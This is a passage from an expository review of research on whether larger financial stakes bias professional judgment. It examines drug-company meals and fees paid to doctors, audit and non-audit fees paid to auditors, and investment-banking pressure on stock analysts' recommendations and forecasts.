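However, the real curves may be flatter than the table suggests, because the one-meal figures are adjusted for differences between doctors while the four-day figures are raw rates. Companies may concentrate their visits on specialists who would prescribe more anyway, which would inflate the raw rates. UCSF's *With a Free Meal from Pharma, Doctors Are More Likely to Prescribe* (2016), a summary from the university where most of the team worked, reports a gentler rise, with doctors up to twice as likely to prescribe the promoted drug after one meal and up to three times as likely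 after several. The rates for Crestor also seem to level off. Fierce Pharma reports a share of almost 14 percent among doctors with three meals and a little more than 15 percent among those with four.

### More money or more visits?

Each additional meal comes with another sales visit, so the visits rather than the food may explain why prescribing rises with the number of meals. Repeated visits can also create a personal tie. DeJong told TCTMD that it is hard to turn away a representative whom a doctor has known for 15 years and who is bringing lunch for the whole staff.

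Comparing cheap meals with expensive ones should help, because the comparison is of the price of a visit rather than the number of visits. DeJong and colleagues found higher prescribing among doctors whose meals cost more than $20. Fierce Pharma reports this pattern for every drug except Pristiq. But expensive meals may also last longer, and a two-hour dinner leaves more time for a sales talk than 15 minutes over sandwiches.

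Each additional sales visit can affect prescribing less than the one before. The systematic review *Association between physicians’ interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices* describes a study by Sondergaard and colleagues of sales visits to general practitioners. The odds ratio in favour of the promoted drug was 2.39 for the first visit, a further 1.51 for the second, and a further 1.06 for the third, which was not statistically significant. A researcher who saw only the cost of lunches at those visits might conclude that the effect of money levels off, even if doctors had just heard all that the representative had to say. Sondergaard and colleagues warned that representatives may also have chosen practices that were more likely to adopt the drug.

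### Sorting doctors by dollars

Some studies group doctors by the total value of what they received. *Pharma gifts to providers result in more branded, expensive prescriptions* (Medical Xpress, 2017) reports that in Washington, DC, brand-name drugs made up 25.7 percent of claims for doctors who received no gifts, 30.3 percent for those who received less than $500 a year, and 39.9 percent for those who received more. The gap between the larger-gift and small-gift groups was about twice the gap between the small-gift and no-gift groups, although Adriane Fugh-Berman, who commented on the results, said that gifts have a powerful effect "no matter their size."

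Those three groups can't establish the shape of the relation, because the average gift in the top group was probably well above $500. Suppose doctors in the lower group received $100 on average and those in the upper group $5,000. The first $100 would then be associated with a difference of 4.6 percentage points, and the next $4,900 with a further 9.6. The second difference is larger in total but much smaller per dollar, so the curve would flatten sharply.

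Older research suggests that expensive benefits can influence doctors even when cheap ones don't. According to *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically*, doctors who attended a company's all-expenses-paid symposium then prescribed two of its drugs about three times as often, though they insisted that the trip had not influenced them. Doctors who received money to attend symposia or do research were also more likely to ask their hospitals to stock the company's drugs, but the review found no such association for industry-paid lunches and dinners.

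This result is some evidence against the idea that small gifts work as well as large ones. But asking a hospital to stock a drug takes more effort than writing a prescription, so a lunch could affect what doctors prescribe without affecting what they ask hospitals to stock. An expenses-paid symposium also involves days of presentations by the sponsor, which could influence doctors apart from the value of the trip.

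### Did the paid doctors already prescribe more?

All these comparisons are vulnerable to selection, because companies may pay doctors who already like their drugs. *Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin* shows how much this could matter. The study included 102,590 doctors, matching those who received payments for long-acting insulin in 2016 with similar doctors who received none. In 2017, the paid doctors had 57.8 more insulin claims on average, but their claims had grown by only 2.4 more than the other group's since 2016.

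About 55 of the 58 extra claims were therefore part of a gap that already existed in 2016. Selection may not explain all of that gap, since years of lunches may already have influenced many of the paid doctors. But comparing doctors only in 2017 would have made the effect of the 2016 payments look more than 20 times as large as the growth that followed them.

*Drug Diffusion through Peer Networks* (Agha and Zeltzer, 2022) provides the best direct comparison of large and small payments. It followed the same doctors from 2014 to 2016 and covered three new blood thinners, Eliquis, Pradaxa and Xarelto. For each drug, about 27 percent of doctors received food or travel, worth an average of $148 over the three years. Only 0.3 percent received fees for speaking, consulting and similar work, which averaged $38,261.

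Agha and Zeltzer found that paid doctors were already prescribing more and more of the drug before their first recorded payment. They removed this trend and estimated how much further prescribing rose with each three-month period in which a doctor received a payment. A period with food added 0.06 patients to an average of 1.11, an increase of 5 percent. A period with a fee added 0.37 patients to an average of 5.94, an increase of 6 percent. (The numbers of patients are small because the data covered only a sample of Medicare patients.)

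Food cost the companies about $30 each time and fees about $3,000, yet the two had nearly the same percentage effect on prescribing. Fees added six times as many patients, but the percentages are a better measure of bias than the patient counts, because most of the doctors who received fees were heart specialists, who already used the drugs far more.

But fees and food influenced prescribing in different ways. Food made doctors more likely to start prescribing the drug and slightly increased their use of its rivals. Fees mainly led existing prescribers to give the drug to more patients, and reduced their use of rival blood thinners. Meals may increase doctors' interest in new blood thinners generally, while speaking fees may make them more loyal to one brand. Counting only prescriptions for the promoted drug would miss this difference.

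Agha and Zeltzer also checked whether the first payment had the largest effect. Its effect was slightly smaller than that of later payments, which is evidence against a jump in prescribing at the first dollar. This evidence is not conclusive, because all three drugs went on sale before the payment records began, so some doctors had probably received payments before their first recorded one.

Agha and Zeltzer report that Carey, Lieber and Miller, using a similar method, found that each payment was associated with a 4 percent increase in prescribing. Because meals make up roughly 80 percent of all payments by number, this mostly estimates the effect of small payments, and it is close to the 5 percent estimate for food in the blood-thinner study.

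### Why pay thousands if lunch works?

Companies seem to be wasting their money on a $3,000 fee if it changes a doctor's own prescribing by about the same percentage as a $30 meal. Agha and Zeltzer estimate that food brought in about $260 of extra revenue per quarter from the doctor who ate it, while a fee brought in only $1,600 from the doctor who earned it.

Companies may pay certain doctors more because other doctors follow their lead, even if the better-paid doctors are no easier to sway. Doctors who received fees shared patients with 62 other doctors on average, and each of those colleagues prescribed about 2 percent more of the drug after the payment. Together, the colleagues added another $5,300 in revenue. A primary care doctor who sees patients return from a respected cardiologist with a new blood thinner may conclude that it is the better drug.

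This also makes it risky to extrapolate from an average return per dollar. Newham and Valente's *The cost of influence* (2024) estimates that payments increased spending on diabetes drugs by $23 for every dollar that doctors received. At that rate, a $15 lunch would add $345 to drug costs, and a $3,000 fee would add $69,000. That $69,000 is ten times the increase that Agha and Zeltzer's estimates imply for a quarter, even when the colleagues' prescriptions are included. The two studies cover different drugs and periods, but the gap is a reason not to assume that every dollar has the same effect.

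### Meals near strict hospitals

Following the same doctor over time shows the effect of one more payment, but it can miss the accumulated effect of a relationship that began years earlier. Grennan, Myers and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the effect of the whole relationship in *No Free Lunch?*. Some teaching hospitals restricted contact with drug companies, which gave sales teams less reason to work in the area. Nearby doctors therefore received fewer meals, even if the restrictions didn't apply to them. Comparing these doctors with similar doctors elsewhere is something like an experiment, provided the restrictions affected their prescribing only through their contact with companies.

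The 2024 manuscript by Grennan and colleagues covers about 12,250 cardiologists and two statins, Lipitor and Crestor, in 2011 and 2012. In the raw data, a drug had a slightly smaller share of the potential market among doctors who had accepted a meal from its maker (3.3 percent) than among those who hadn't (3.6 percent). But the comparison based on hospital restrictions implied that a meal relationship increased the average doctor's prescribing of the drug by 34 percent.

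Selection seems to have hidden the effect here. The companies targeted responsive doctors who would otherwise have prescribed less of their drug than average, and the meals raised their prescribing to roughly other doctors' level. In the insulin study, by contrast, the paid doctors had started from a higher level, so correcting for selection won't necessarily shrink the estimate in every study.

Grennan and colleagues found no meaningful difference in effect between more and less expensive meals. This fits the idea that accepting a meal matters more than its price, but the range of spending was narrow. In 90% of cases, the meals a company gave a doctor totaled no more than $160 in a year. The finding is good evidence against drawing fine distinctions between a $20 lunch and a $100 dinner, but it provides very little evidence about the effect of a $10,000 consulting contract.

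The statin study's estimate of 34 percent is much larger than the 5 percent for food in the blood-thinner study. Agha and Zeltzer attribute the difference mainly to method, though they were discussing an earlier draft of the statin study that put the effect at 73 percent. The blood-thinner study measures the effect of one additional quarter with a payment, while the statin study measures the effect of an entire relationship with a company. Doctors who received food for a blood thinner did so in four quarters on average, and four increases of 5 percent add up to about 20 percent, which narrows the gap. The statin estimate still fell from 73 to 34 percent between drafts, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact number.

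### Who receives the larger payments?

The cardiologists varied widely in how strongly they responded to a meal. Grennan and colleagues estimate that a doctor at the 90th percentile of responsiveness responded about twice as strongly as the average doctor, while the effect on a doctor at the 10th percentile was indistinguishable from zero. Companies directed their meals towards the doctors who responded most.

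If drug companies offer more money to doctors who are already more prone to bias, doctors who receive large payments will show more bias even if the extra money has no effect. Huang and colleagues found evidence of such a pattern among 267 American doctors. In an online experiment, each doctor repeatedly divided money between themselves and a stranger. The researchers classified doctors as altruistic if they clearly gave the stranger's gain more weight than their own, which 18 percent did. On average, the other doctors received $1,775 (111 percent) more a year from drug companies than the altruistic ones did.

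Among doctors who received a payment for a drug at some point, the non-altruistic ones then prescribed more of it, while the altruistic ones prescribed less. A researcher who didn't know about the experiment would see more bias among the better-paid doctors and might attribute the whole difference to the money, when part of it would reflect what kind of doctor accepts, or attracts, more money. The sample included only about 48 altruistic doctors, so the size of the difference between the two groups is uncertain, but the same problem applies to any comparison of large payments with small ones.

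### The industry's reply

Drug companies object that they visit doctors who already prescribe their drugs. Doctors may also choose to attend events about drugs they like, as DeJong and colleagues acknowledge. The objection is strong against simple comparisons of paid and unpaid doctors, and the insulin figures support it, but it is much weaker against the newer studies. Agha and Zeltzer found that prescribing accelerated after the first payment even when they allowed for the earlier trend, and the statin companies had courted doctors who would otherwise have prescribed less.

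The companies also argue that meals give busy doctors time to learn about new drugs. Even Adams Dudley, the senior researcher on the meals study, told UCSF that there was no standard way of getting such information to doctors. If a representative tells a doctor something true and useful, a change in prescribing may be an improvement.

The extra statin prescribing may well have benefited patients. American guidelines in 2013 implied that many more people should take statins, and Grennan and colleagues estimate that drug-company meals for doctors benefited consumers overall by countering this underuse. The estimate depends on how badly doctors were under-prescribing. If they had not been, the same model implies that the meals would have harmed consumers, partly by moving patients from cheap generics to brands that cost about seven times as much. Huang and colleagues also found that payments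 for heart drugs with few close substitutes increased prescribing among both altruistic and non-altruistic doctors, as one would expect if both groups were learning something useful.

The argument that payments change prescribing by informing doctors is weaker for blood thinners. These drugs prevent strokes but can cause dangerous bleeding, so a well-informed doctor should be more careful with patients who bleed easily. Agha and Zeltzer found that food payments increased prescribing by 1.7 percent both for patients at high risk of bleeding and for those at low risk. They also found no improvement in how well doctors followed guidelines about which patients stood to benefit.

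Payments were also associated with more prescribing of drugs about which doctors had little to learn. *Association between industry payments and prescribing costly medications* examined 667,278 doctors and several expensive drugs of uncertain benefit, including pills that combined two medicines and may have offered only convenience. Doctors who received any industry payment had higher odds of prescribing these drugs, and the association was stronger when the money came from the drug's own maker. Selection could still explain some of this association, since the study didn't isolate the effect of the payments as the statin study tried to do.

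The argument that payments change prescribing by informing doctors is easier to make for lunches than for large fees. A cardiologist whom a company pays to explain a blood thinner to colleagues presumably knows the drug well already, yet after the payment he prescribes more of it and less of the competing drugs. He may have learned something while preparing the talk, but he could also lose thousands of dollars in future fees if the company stops inviting him.

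## Do auditors go easier on clients who pay them more?

Companies pay the auditors who check their accounts, even though the audit exists for investors and lenders, who need to know whether managers have described the company's finances honestly. This leaves auditors more financially vulnerable than a cardiologist, who can lose a speaking contract and still earn a living from patients. A committee of the company's board usually chooses the auditor, and shareholders often vote on the choice.

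Most of the auditor's stake is future business. *The Impact of Auditor-Provided Non-Audit Services on Audit Quality* (Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano, 2023) describes the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo's 1981 theory. Suppose an audit costs $1.2 million in the first year, because the staff have to learn the client's business, and $800,000 a year after that. If the fee is always $1 million, the auditor loses $200,000 in the first year and then makes $200,000 a year. An auditor who expects to keep the client for another five years has $1 million to lose, and the client's managers can threaten to hire somebody else. Non-audit services, such as consulting and tax advice, add to the stake and tend to be more profitable than audits.

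### Signs of leniency

Researchers can't observe an auditor's private discussions with a client's managers, so they look for signs of leniency in published documents. The most common method uses accruals, the difference between a company's reported profit and the cash its operations brought in. If a company reports a profit of $10 million but its operations brought in only $6 million in cash, its accruals are $4 million. Much of that may be legitimate. Customers may not yet have paid for goods they have received, for example. A statistical model might predict accruals of $3 million from the company's industry, equipment and sales growth. Researchers would then treat the unexplained $1 million as a sign that managers may have adjusted the figures and that the auditor let them.

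The unexplained part may also reflect a poor model. Quick and colleagues add that accruals reverse over time, so a new finance chief who writes off too much in one year will raise profits in later years, whatever the auditor does.

Another sign of a bad audit is a profit that exactly meets analysts' forecasts or beats them by a cent a share. Some companies manage this by adjusting their accounts, but others do it by selling more. Restatements, in which a company corrects its earlier accounts, are better evidence because they mean the auditor approved figures with a serious error. But they are rare, which makes it hard to detect anything but a large effect.

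Finally, researchers count going-concern warnings. American auditors must include one in the audit report when they have substantial doubt that a company will survive the next year. Managers dread these warnings because they can scare off lenders and so cause the failure that the auditor warned of. An auditor may therefore leave out a warning as a favour to the client. But many struggling companies recover, so an auditor who issues more warnings isn't necessarily a better judge.

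### Enron and the three meanings of a large fee

Enron, a Texas energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed soon afterwards. According to Habib (2012), in *Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality*, Enron had paid Andersen about $26 million for non-audit work and roughly the same amount for audit work, so the total was about $52 million.

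Whether Enron was an unusually large stake for Andersen depends on what its fees are compared with. The table compares Enron with an invented shop chain that pays a small local firm $60,000 for its audit and buys no other services from it.

| Measure | Enron | Shop chain |
|---|---|---|
| Total fees | About $52 million | $60,000 |
| Ratio of non-audit to audit fees | About 1 | 0 |
| Client importance, for a firm earning $5 billion (Enron) or $200,000 (shop chain) | About 1 percent | 30 percent |

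The $5 billion is a round figure for a very large audit firm. Measured by client importance, the shop chain's auditor has far more reason to be lenient than Andersen did. But the partners who dealt with Enron worked in one city. If their office earned $200 million a year, Enron's fees would have been 26 percent of that.

Habib quotes the accounting scholars DeFond and Francis, who argue that there is no evidence that non-audit fees caused Andersen's problems at Enron, though people often cite the case as proof that consulting fees corrupt auditors. Andersen earned about as much from the audit as from the consulting, so it would have had a strong reason to keep Enron happy even without the consulting fees.

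### The first fee disclosures

Until 2001, American researchers had little information about what companies paid their auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, then began requiring companies to publish their audit and non-audit fees. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson (2002) collected the first disclosures from 3,074 companies. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices* reports that the SEC had expected a little over a quarter of audit clients to buy non-audit services, but more than 95 percent of these companies did. On average, non-audit work made up about half of what they paid their auditor, as it did at Enron.

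Frankel and his colleagues found that companies with high non-audit fees were less likely to fall just short of analysts' forecasts and more likely to meet them or beat them by a cent. A typical company in the top quarter by non-audit share of fees was 8 percent more likely to meet or just beat the forecast than one in the bottom quarter. Companies with high non-audit fees also had larger unexplained accruals.

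However, non-audit fees were unrelated to whether a company reported a slight increase in profit over the previous year, another target that managers like to hit. Nelson argued that this was because investors at the time cared mainly about forecasts. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a missing effect can always be explained by saying that managers were aiming for a different target.

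The study influenced the drafters of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, according to Habib, who says they relied on it when writing the 2002 law, which banned nine types of non-audit services for audit clients. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) soon challenged the study in *Do nonaudit services compromise auditor independence?*. They adjusted the accruals for each company's performance, because a company that is growing quickly or doing badly may have unusual accruals and also need more consultants. According to Quick and colleagues, non-audit fees were still linked to the overall size of unexplained accruals, but not to the accruals that raised profits, which a lenient auditor would be most likely to overlook. Ashbaugh and colleagues also found no significant link between fees and meeting forecasts.

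*Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) similarly found no significant association between going-concern warnings and non-audit fees, audit fees or the total of the two.

Results can also depend on how researchers measure the fee. The accounting professor David Larcker and a colleague used fee data from 2000 and 2001 covering more than 5,000 company-years, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Do Accountants Who Act as Consultants Take Greater Care or Cut Corners*. Quick and colleagues report that, in the same data, accruals tended to be worse when non-audit work made up a larger share of the fees, but better when the client was more important to the auditor.

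One reason is that the ratio of consulting fees to audit fees rises when a company pays less for its audit. Suppose two companies each buy $100,000 of consulting from their auditors, but one pays $100,000 for its audit and the other pays $400,000. The first has a ratio of 1 and the second only 0.25, although the second company's auditor has more at stake ($500,000, compared with $200,000). If the first company's accounts turn out to be worse, the cause may be that its auditor did less checking, rather than that the auditor went easy on the company because of the consulting fees.

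Jere Francis, whom Habib quotes on Enron, wrote in 2004 that the original study had upset the accounting establishment. He observed that leading journals rarely publish replications or findings of no effect, but had done so in this case. His remark is a reason not to settle the matter by counting published papers, though it doesn't show that the challenges are wrong.

### Paying for more work

Unlike a free lunch given to a doctor, an audit fee pays for hours of work. In *Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies*, Geiger and Rama (2003) found that financially stressed manufacturers with higher audit fees were more likely to receive going-concern warnings. Non-audit fees made no significant difference. Frankel and colleagues likewise found that companies with higher audit fees showed fewer signs of earnings management.

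A company in trouble takes longer to audit and exposes the auditor to more risk, so it pays a higher fee and is also more likely to deserve a warning. A link between higher fees and more warnings therefore doesn't show that higher pay makes auditors more willing to warn. Geiger and Rama adjusted for financial stress, but an auditor inside the company sees problems that researchers can't. The extra hours may also uncover more problems. In either case, auditors could go easier on high-paying clients without it showing in the totals.

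Non-audit work can improve an audit too. An accountant who handles a company's taxes may learn things that help in judging whether the company will survive. Several studies in the review by Quick and colleagues found better audits where the auditor also gave tax advice. Comparing fees with audit quality therefore shows only the net effect of the auditor's extra knowledge and the prospect of losing the fees.

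One way to separate the effect of financial incentives from that of knowledge gained through consulting is to look at future fees. An auditor can't yet have learned anything from next year's consulting work, but the hope of winning it could affect this year's judgment. Quick and colleagues cite a study by Causholli and others (2014), which found that before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies that went on to buy more non-audit services had shown more signs of earnings management. The link disappeared after the law. Causholli and others found no such link for restatements or going-concern warnings, so the evidence is limited to milder forms of leniency. It fits DeAngelo's theory better than most results based on current fees do, because the theory is about future profit.

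Non-audit work might also harm audits without making anyone favour the client. Roddel (2020), writing for the University of Notre Dame, describes research by Erik Beardsley and others on audit offices that heavily emphasised consulting. Audit quality suffered in certain cases, apparently because the offices were distracted. If so, even a client that bought no consulting could get a worse audit, and researchers couldn't explain why by measuring that client's fees.

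### Important clients of local offices

Big audit firms have so many clients that none matters much to the firm as a whole. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, therefore looked at local offices, which sign up clients, run the audits and issue the reports. They studied 6,747 American companies that the largest audit firms audited for the 1996 financial year, through 499 offices. Each firm's largest client accounted for less than 0.2 percent of the combined sales of all the firm's clients, while the average client accounted for about 8 percent of the combined sales of its local office's clients.

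Among 2,439 companies that were losing money or running short of cash, 224 received going-concern warnings. After adjusting for financial health and other differences, Reynolds and Francis found that more important clients were more likely to receive a warning. Their estimate implies that the odds of a warning rose about 13 percent for every 10 percentage points of client importance. The p-value was 0.06, so the evidence is only suggestive.

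The result for accruals was firmer. Among 4,952 companies, unexplained accruals averaged 8.7 percent of a company's assets, and they were lower by about 0.4 percent of assets for each extra 10 percentage points of importance to the auditor. Auditors seemed to allow their most important clients slightly less freedom, the opposite of what one would expect if higher fees made them lenient.

One weakness of this study is its measure of client importance. Fee data were not yet public, so Reynolds and Francis used the logarithm of each client's sales, divided by the sum of the logarithms for all the office's listed clients. Suppose an office has two clients, with sales of $10 million and $10 billion. The formula gives the larger client only 64 percent of the office's business, even though its sales are a thousand times as large. In an office with ten clients, every client's share will be near 10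 percent. The measure therefore depends heavily on how many clients an office has, and the findings may partly reflect small offices being stricter. The results for warnings were still present without the very smallest and very largest offices, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

(Francis sent the paper to the SEC in September 2000, while it was considering a ban on consulting for audit clients, and argued that dependence on large clients did not make auditors lenient. His professorship was named after KPMG, one of the five big audit firms.)

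Later researchers used actual fees. Li (2009), in *Does Client Importance Affect Auditor Independence at the Office Level?*, found no significant relation between a distressed client's share of an audit office's revenue and going-concern warnings in 2001, before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. By 2003, clients that provided a larger share of revenue were receiving more warnings. But Kao, Li and Zhang, in *Did SOX influence the association between fee dependence and auditors' propensity*, extended the data to 2011 and found little association after 2003. They concluded that auditors' strictness in 2003 was probably a temporary reaction to public scrutiny.

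*Client Importance and Audit Quality at the Individual Audit Partner* looked at partners as well as offices, and measured each client's share of a partner's total fees. As this share rose, going-concern warnings became more likely and unexplained accruals became smaller. Both results also held for the client's share of the partner's non-audit fees. This may again be partly because riskier clients pay for more work, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that auditors routinely protect the clients they depend on most for fees.

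### Reputation and lawsuits

Reynolds and Francis attribute their results to what an auditor could lose from a bad audit. They calculate that if General Motors' shares fell by 10 percent and investors sued for the loss, the claim would exceed the annual worldwide revenue of any of the big audit firms. They also point to local reputation, citing Wilson and Grimlund's (1990) finding that after the SEC criticised an audit, the office responsible had more trouble keeping and attracting clients than the firm's other offices did.

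These risks make auditors stricter with large clients than with small ones only if they grow faster than the fees. Suppose a small client is worth $200,000 in future profit to its auditor, and approving its dubious accounts carries a 1 percent chance of a $10 million lawsuit. The expected cost is $100,000, so a purely selfish auditor gives in. Audit fees don't rise in proportion to a company's size, so a client ten times as large might be worth only four times as much to the auditor, or $800,000. But its investors could lose ten times as much, which would raise the expected cost of giving in to $1 million. The same selfish auditor would then refuse, and so be less biased with the larger client despite having more profit at stake.

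In *Client Importance, Institutional Improvements, and Audit Quality in China*, Chen, Wu and Sun (2011) studied how often individual auditors expressed reservations about a company's accounts. From 1995 to 2000, auditors were less likely to do so for clients who were important to them. From 2001 to 2004, when laws and regulations protected investors better, they were more likely to do so for important clients. Other things in China also changed over those years, but the reversal suggests that the effect of a financial stake isn't fixed and may depend on the rules auditors work under.

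Carmona, Momparler and Lassala (2015), in *The relationship between non-audit fees and audit quality*, found no sign that non-audit fees harmed the audits of listed companies in a country with little risk of litigation. They estimated audit fees, non-audit fees and accruals together, because each might affect the others. If only lawsuits kept auditors honest, auditors should be more lenient where lawsuits are rare. Professional standards or fear for their reputation may be enough to restrain auditors there. But neither stopped Andersen's partners from approving Enron's accounts, even though they had an entire firm to lose.

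### Actual and perceived quality

In Habib's meta-analysis of 42 studies, companies with a higher non-audit share of auditor fees tended to have lower-quality financial reporting, but the correlation was only 0.02. The non-audit share therefore statistically accounted for just 0.04 percent of the variation in reporting quality. The correlation was statistically significant because the studies covered so many companies. When Habib used total fees instead, it fell to 0.0088 and was no longer significant.

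An average this small can hide real effects in some settings, and Habib found that the studies differed by far more than chance would explain. The correlation was 0.03 for missing going-concern warnings and slightly negative for restatements.

Quick and colleagues reviewed 124 studies published between 1985 and 2022 and found no clear evidence that non-audit fees reduce actual audit quality. Of the 19 studies that examined going-concern warnings, ten found no link to non-audit fees, four found fewer warnings where those fees were higher, and five had mixed results. Most of the British studies, however, did find worse audits where non-audit fees were higher.

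Studies that find no link between fees and leniency could be missing real bias. Lim and Tan (2008), in *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality*, note that accruals and going-concern warnings may be too crude to reveal leniency. Biswas, Griffin and Lont (2025), in *Long term trends in non‐audit fees and audit quality*, tried to address this by grouping companies to reduce measurement error, which tends to make real effects look smaller. They found that higher non-audit fees reduced the percentage of companies receiving going-concern warnings around the time of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange also found fewer warnings for distressed Australian companies with higher non-audit fees. These results don't overturn the earlier ones, but they make the concern that led to the Act harder to dismiss.

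Investors have been more suspicious of high non-audit fees than most of the evidence on actual audit quality justifies. In the review by Quick and colleagues, most studies of perceptions found that investors trusted the audit less when non-audit fees were higher. For example, shareholders were more likely to vote against keeping the auditor, and share prices responded less to reported profits. Ghosh, Kallapur and Moon (2009) found that the share price response to profits didn't vary with the non-audit share of a client's fees, but was weaker when the client's non-audit fees were a larger share of the audit firm's revenue. Investors may have been paying attention to the share of the firm's revenue, which is the more sensible measure. They may also have been reacting to the possibility that a company that needs a lot of consulting could be in trouble.

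Quick and colleagues conclude that banning non-audit services is hard to justify as a way to improve audits, but can be justified as a way to maintain confidence in them. But if investors are wrong about how the fees affect audits, a ban deprives companies of a useful service to accommodate their mistake.

Hardly any of this research was designed to find out how bias changes as fees rise. A little consulting might improve an audit by teaching the auditor about the business, while a lot might make the auditor dependent on the client. A study that tests only for a straight-line relation could miss that pattern. Quick and colleagues list this as an open question, although some legal caps on non-audit fees already assume that the harm starts at high levels. A German study in their review, by Ratzinger-Sakel (2013), is consistent with that assumption. It found fewer warnings only among companies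 that paid high non-audit fees, were in extreme financial distress, and were audited by one of the four largest firms.

New data may not settle the question, because very high non-audit fees have become less common. Audit Analytics' *Nineteen Year Review of Audit and Non Audit Fee Trends* puts non-audit fees at 17.7 percent of total fees in 2020, compared with the roughly half that Frankel and his colleagues found in 2001. If auditors become lenient only when they earn as much from consulting as from the audit, most companies no longer pay enough in consulting fees for researchers to observe the effect.

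## Do stock analysts and rating agencies shade their opinions more when more business is at stake?

Stock analysts study companies and tell investors whether to buy, hold or sell the shares. Many work for investment banks, which earn fees from the same companies for selling their new shares and bonds and advising them on mergers. Analysts' opinions are easier to study than audits because several analysts usually rate the same company at the same time on the same scale. Researchers can therefore compare an analyst whose employer has a lot of business at stake with others whose employers have less.

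### Why a bank's analyst might praise a company

A company that plans to sell shares would rather hire a bank whose analyst recommends its stock. Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, cite surveys of executives who had taken their companies public. About 75 percent said the research department and its analyst's reputation were key factors in choosing a lead underwriter, the bank that manages the sale. Analysts who helped win such deals could earn bonuses two to four times those of other analysts. In 1992, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on an internal Morgan Stanley memo that set out a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients."

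Analysts can also face pressure from their employer's brokerage business, which earns a commission whenever a client trades. Praise for a stock tends to produce more trading than criticism, because anyone can buy the stock but most sellers are people who already own it.

Michaely and Womack examined 391 companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 and 1991. They compared 112 "buy" recommendations from the lead underwriters' analysts with 102 from analysts elsewhere. Over the following year, the shares that underwriters' analysts recommended did 5.3 percent worse than those of similar-sized companies, while the shares that other analysts recommended did 13.1 percent better. At 12 of the 14 main brokerage firms, the firm's recommendations of other banks' clients did better in the long run than its recommendations of its own clients, so incompetence at a few banks can't easily explain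 the difference.

This comparison records only whether the bank had a relationship with the company, not how much business was at stake. It is also open to selection bias, since a company may hire a bank because the bank's analyst already admires the company. That analyst's optimism can be sincere and still be as wrong as optimism influenced by the bank's business.

### A shallow gradient

*Do Analyst Conflicts Matter?* (Agrawal and Chen, 2008) measures the stake as the share of an employer's revenue that came from investment banking and, separately, the share from brokerage commissions. Agrawal and Chen chose these measures because a single analyst's opinion of a company could hardly affect them. They matched the figures for 232 securities firms to 110,493 recommendations that 4,089 analysts made from 1994 to 2003. Investment banking typically provided about 14 percent of the employer's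 revenue and brokerage about 29 percent.

The measure resembles client importance in auditing, but it covers all of a firm's banking business instead of the business from one client. An advantage is that it includes companies the firm hopes to win as clients. But it gives an analyst the same stake in a company about to pay for advice on a huge merger as in one that will never need a bank. That imprecision probably makes the relation look weaker than it is.

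To measure optimism, Agrawal and Chen put recommendations on a scale from 1 (strong sell) to 5 (strong buy). At the end of each quarter, they subtracted the median recommendation for a stock from each analyst's own. An analyst who rated a stock 5 when the median was 4 counted as optimistic by one point, regardless of how good the company was. About half of the recommendations matched the median, and 25.75 percent were above it.

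Analysts were more likely to issue above-median recommendations when their employers earned a larger share of revenue from investment banking. Each extra percentage point in that share raised the chance by about 0.127 percentage points. An increase of one standard deviation (11.9 points) raised it by 1.5 points, or 5.9 percent of the base rate. For the share of revenue from brokerage, an increase of one standard deviation (24.75 points) raised the chance by only 0.27 points, or about 1 percent of the base rate.

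If optimism rose at a constant rate with investment banking's share of revenue, analysts would be optimistic about 24 percent of the time at a firm with no investment banking and 30 percent of the time at a firm that earned half its revenue from it. Across thousands of recommendations, that difference could move a lot of money. But even if banking caused the whole difference, about four in five of the optimistic recommendations at the second firm would have been optimistic anyway.

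Agrawal and Chen fitted a single smooth curve to the data, so they established that optimism tends to rise with the stake, but not the shape of the rise. A jump between firms with no banking business and firms with a little could also have produced a positive slope. The raw averages only partly fit the trend. The banking share fell from 13.9 percent for strong buys to 11.6 percent for sells, as expected, but it was highest, at 16.3 percent, for the 1,356 strong sells.

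The estimate is also less certain than the sample size suggests, because a recommendation could be counted again at each quarter-end for a year and all the analysts at a firm shared the same stake.

The slope was also about 1.7 times as steep during the stock market bubble, from January 1996 to March 2000, as in the years just after it. Banks were then competing for a near-record number of deals, so the same share of revenue may have meant more money and more pressure. For brokerage, the relation was negative during the bubble and positive afterwards. Agrawal and Chen suggest that analysts may have turned to generating commissions once regulators and journalists were watching investment banking, but this is a guess. The change of sign is a reason not to put much weight on the 1 percent average for brokerage.

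### Forecasts that results soon test

Analysts also forecast companies' profits. *Analyst Conflicts and Research Quality* (Agrawal and Chen, 2012) tested whether these forecasts varied with the employer's stake, using more than 170,000 forecasts of the next quarterly earnings per share and more than 38,000 forecasts of earnings growth over a longer period, usually three to five years.

The quarterly forecasts were neither more biased nor less accurate at firms that depended more on investment banking or brokerage. This was true even for technology companies and during the late 1990s, when the pressure on analysts was probably greatest.

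Long-term growth forecasts did rise with the brokerage share. They were about 0.82 percentage points a year higher at a firm at the 75th percentile of that share than at one at the 25th, compared with a median forecast of 16 percent. Over five years, a company earning $100 million would grow to earn $210 million at 16 percent a year and about $218 million at 16.82 percent.

| What the analyst produces | When results test it | Relation to investment-banking share | Relation to brokerage share |
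|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly earnings forecast | Within months | None found | None found |
| Long-term growth forecast | After several years | None overall, but higher for technology companies | Higher |
| Recommendation | No fixed date | More optimistic | Slightly more optimistic |

Agrawal and Chen think reputation explains the contrast. If an analyst inflates a quarterly forecast, the next earnings announcement will expose the error. By the time anyone can check a five-year growth forecast, the analyst may have revised it several times or changed jobs, and a "buy" recommendation has no set date on which it can be proved wrong. In the model of the consultant who shades her scores, quick checking raises the penalty for each point of shading, so she shades less for the same payment.

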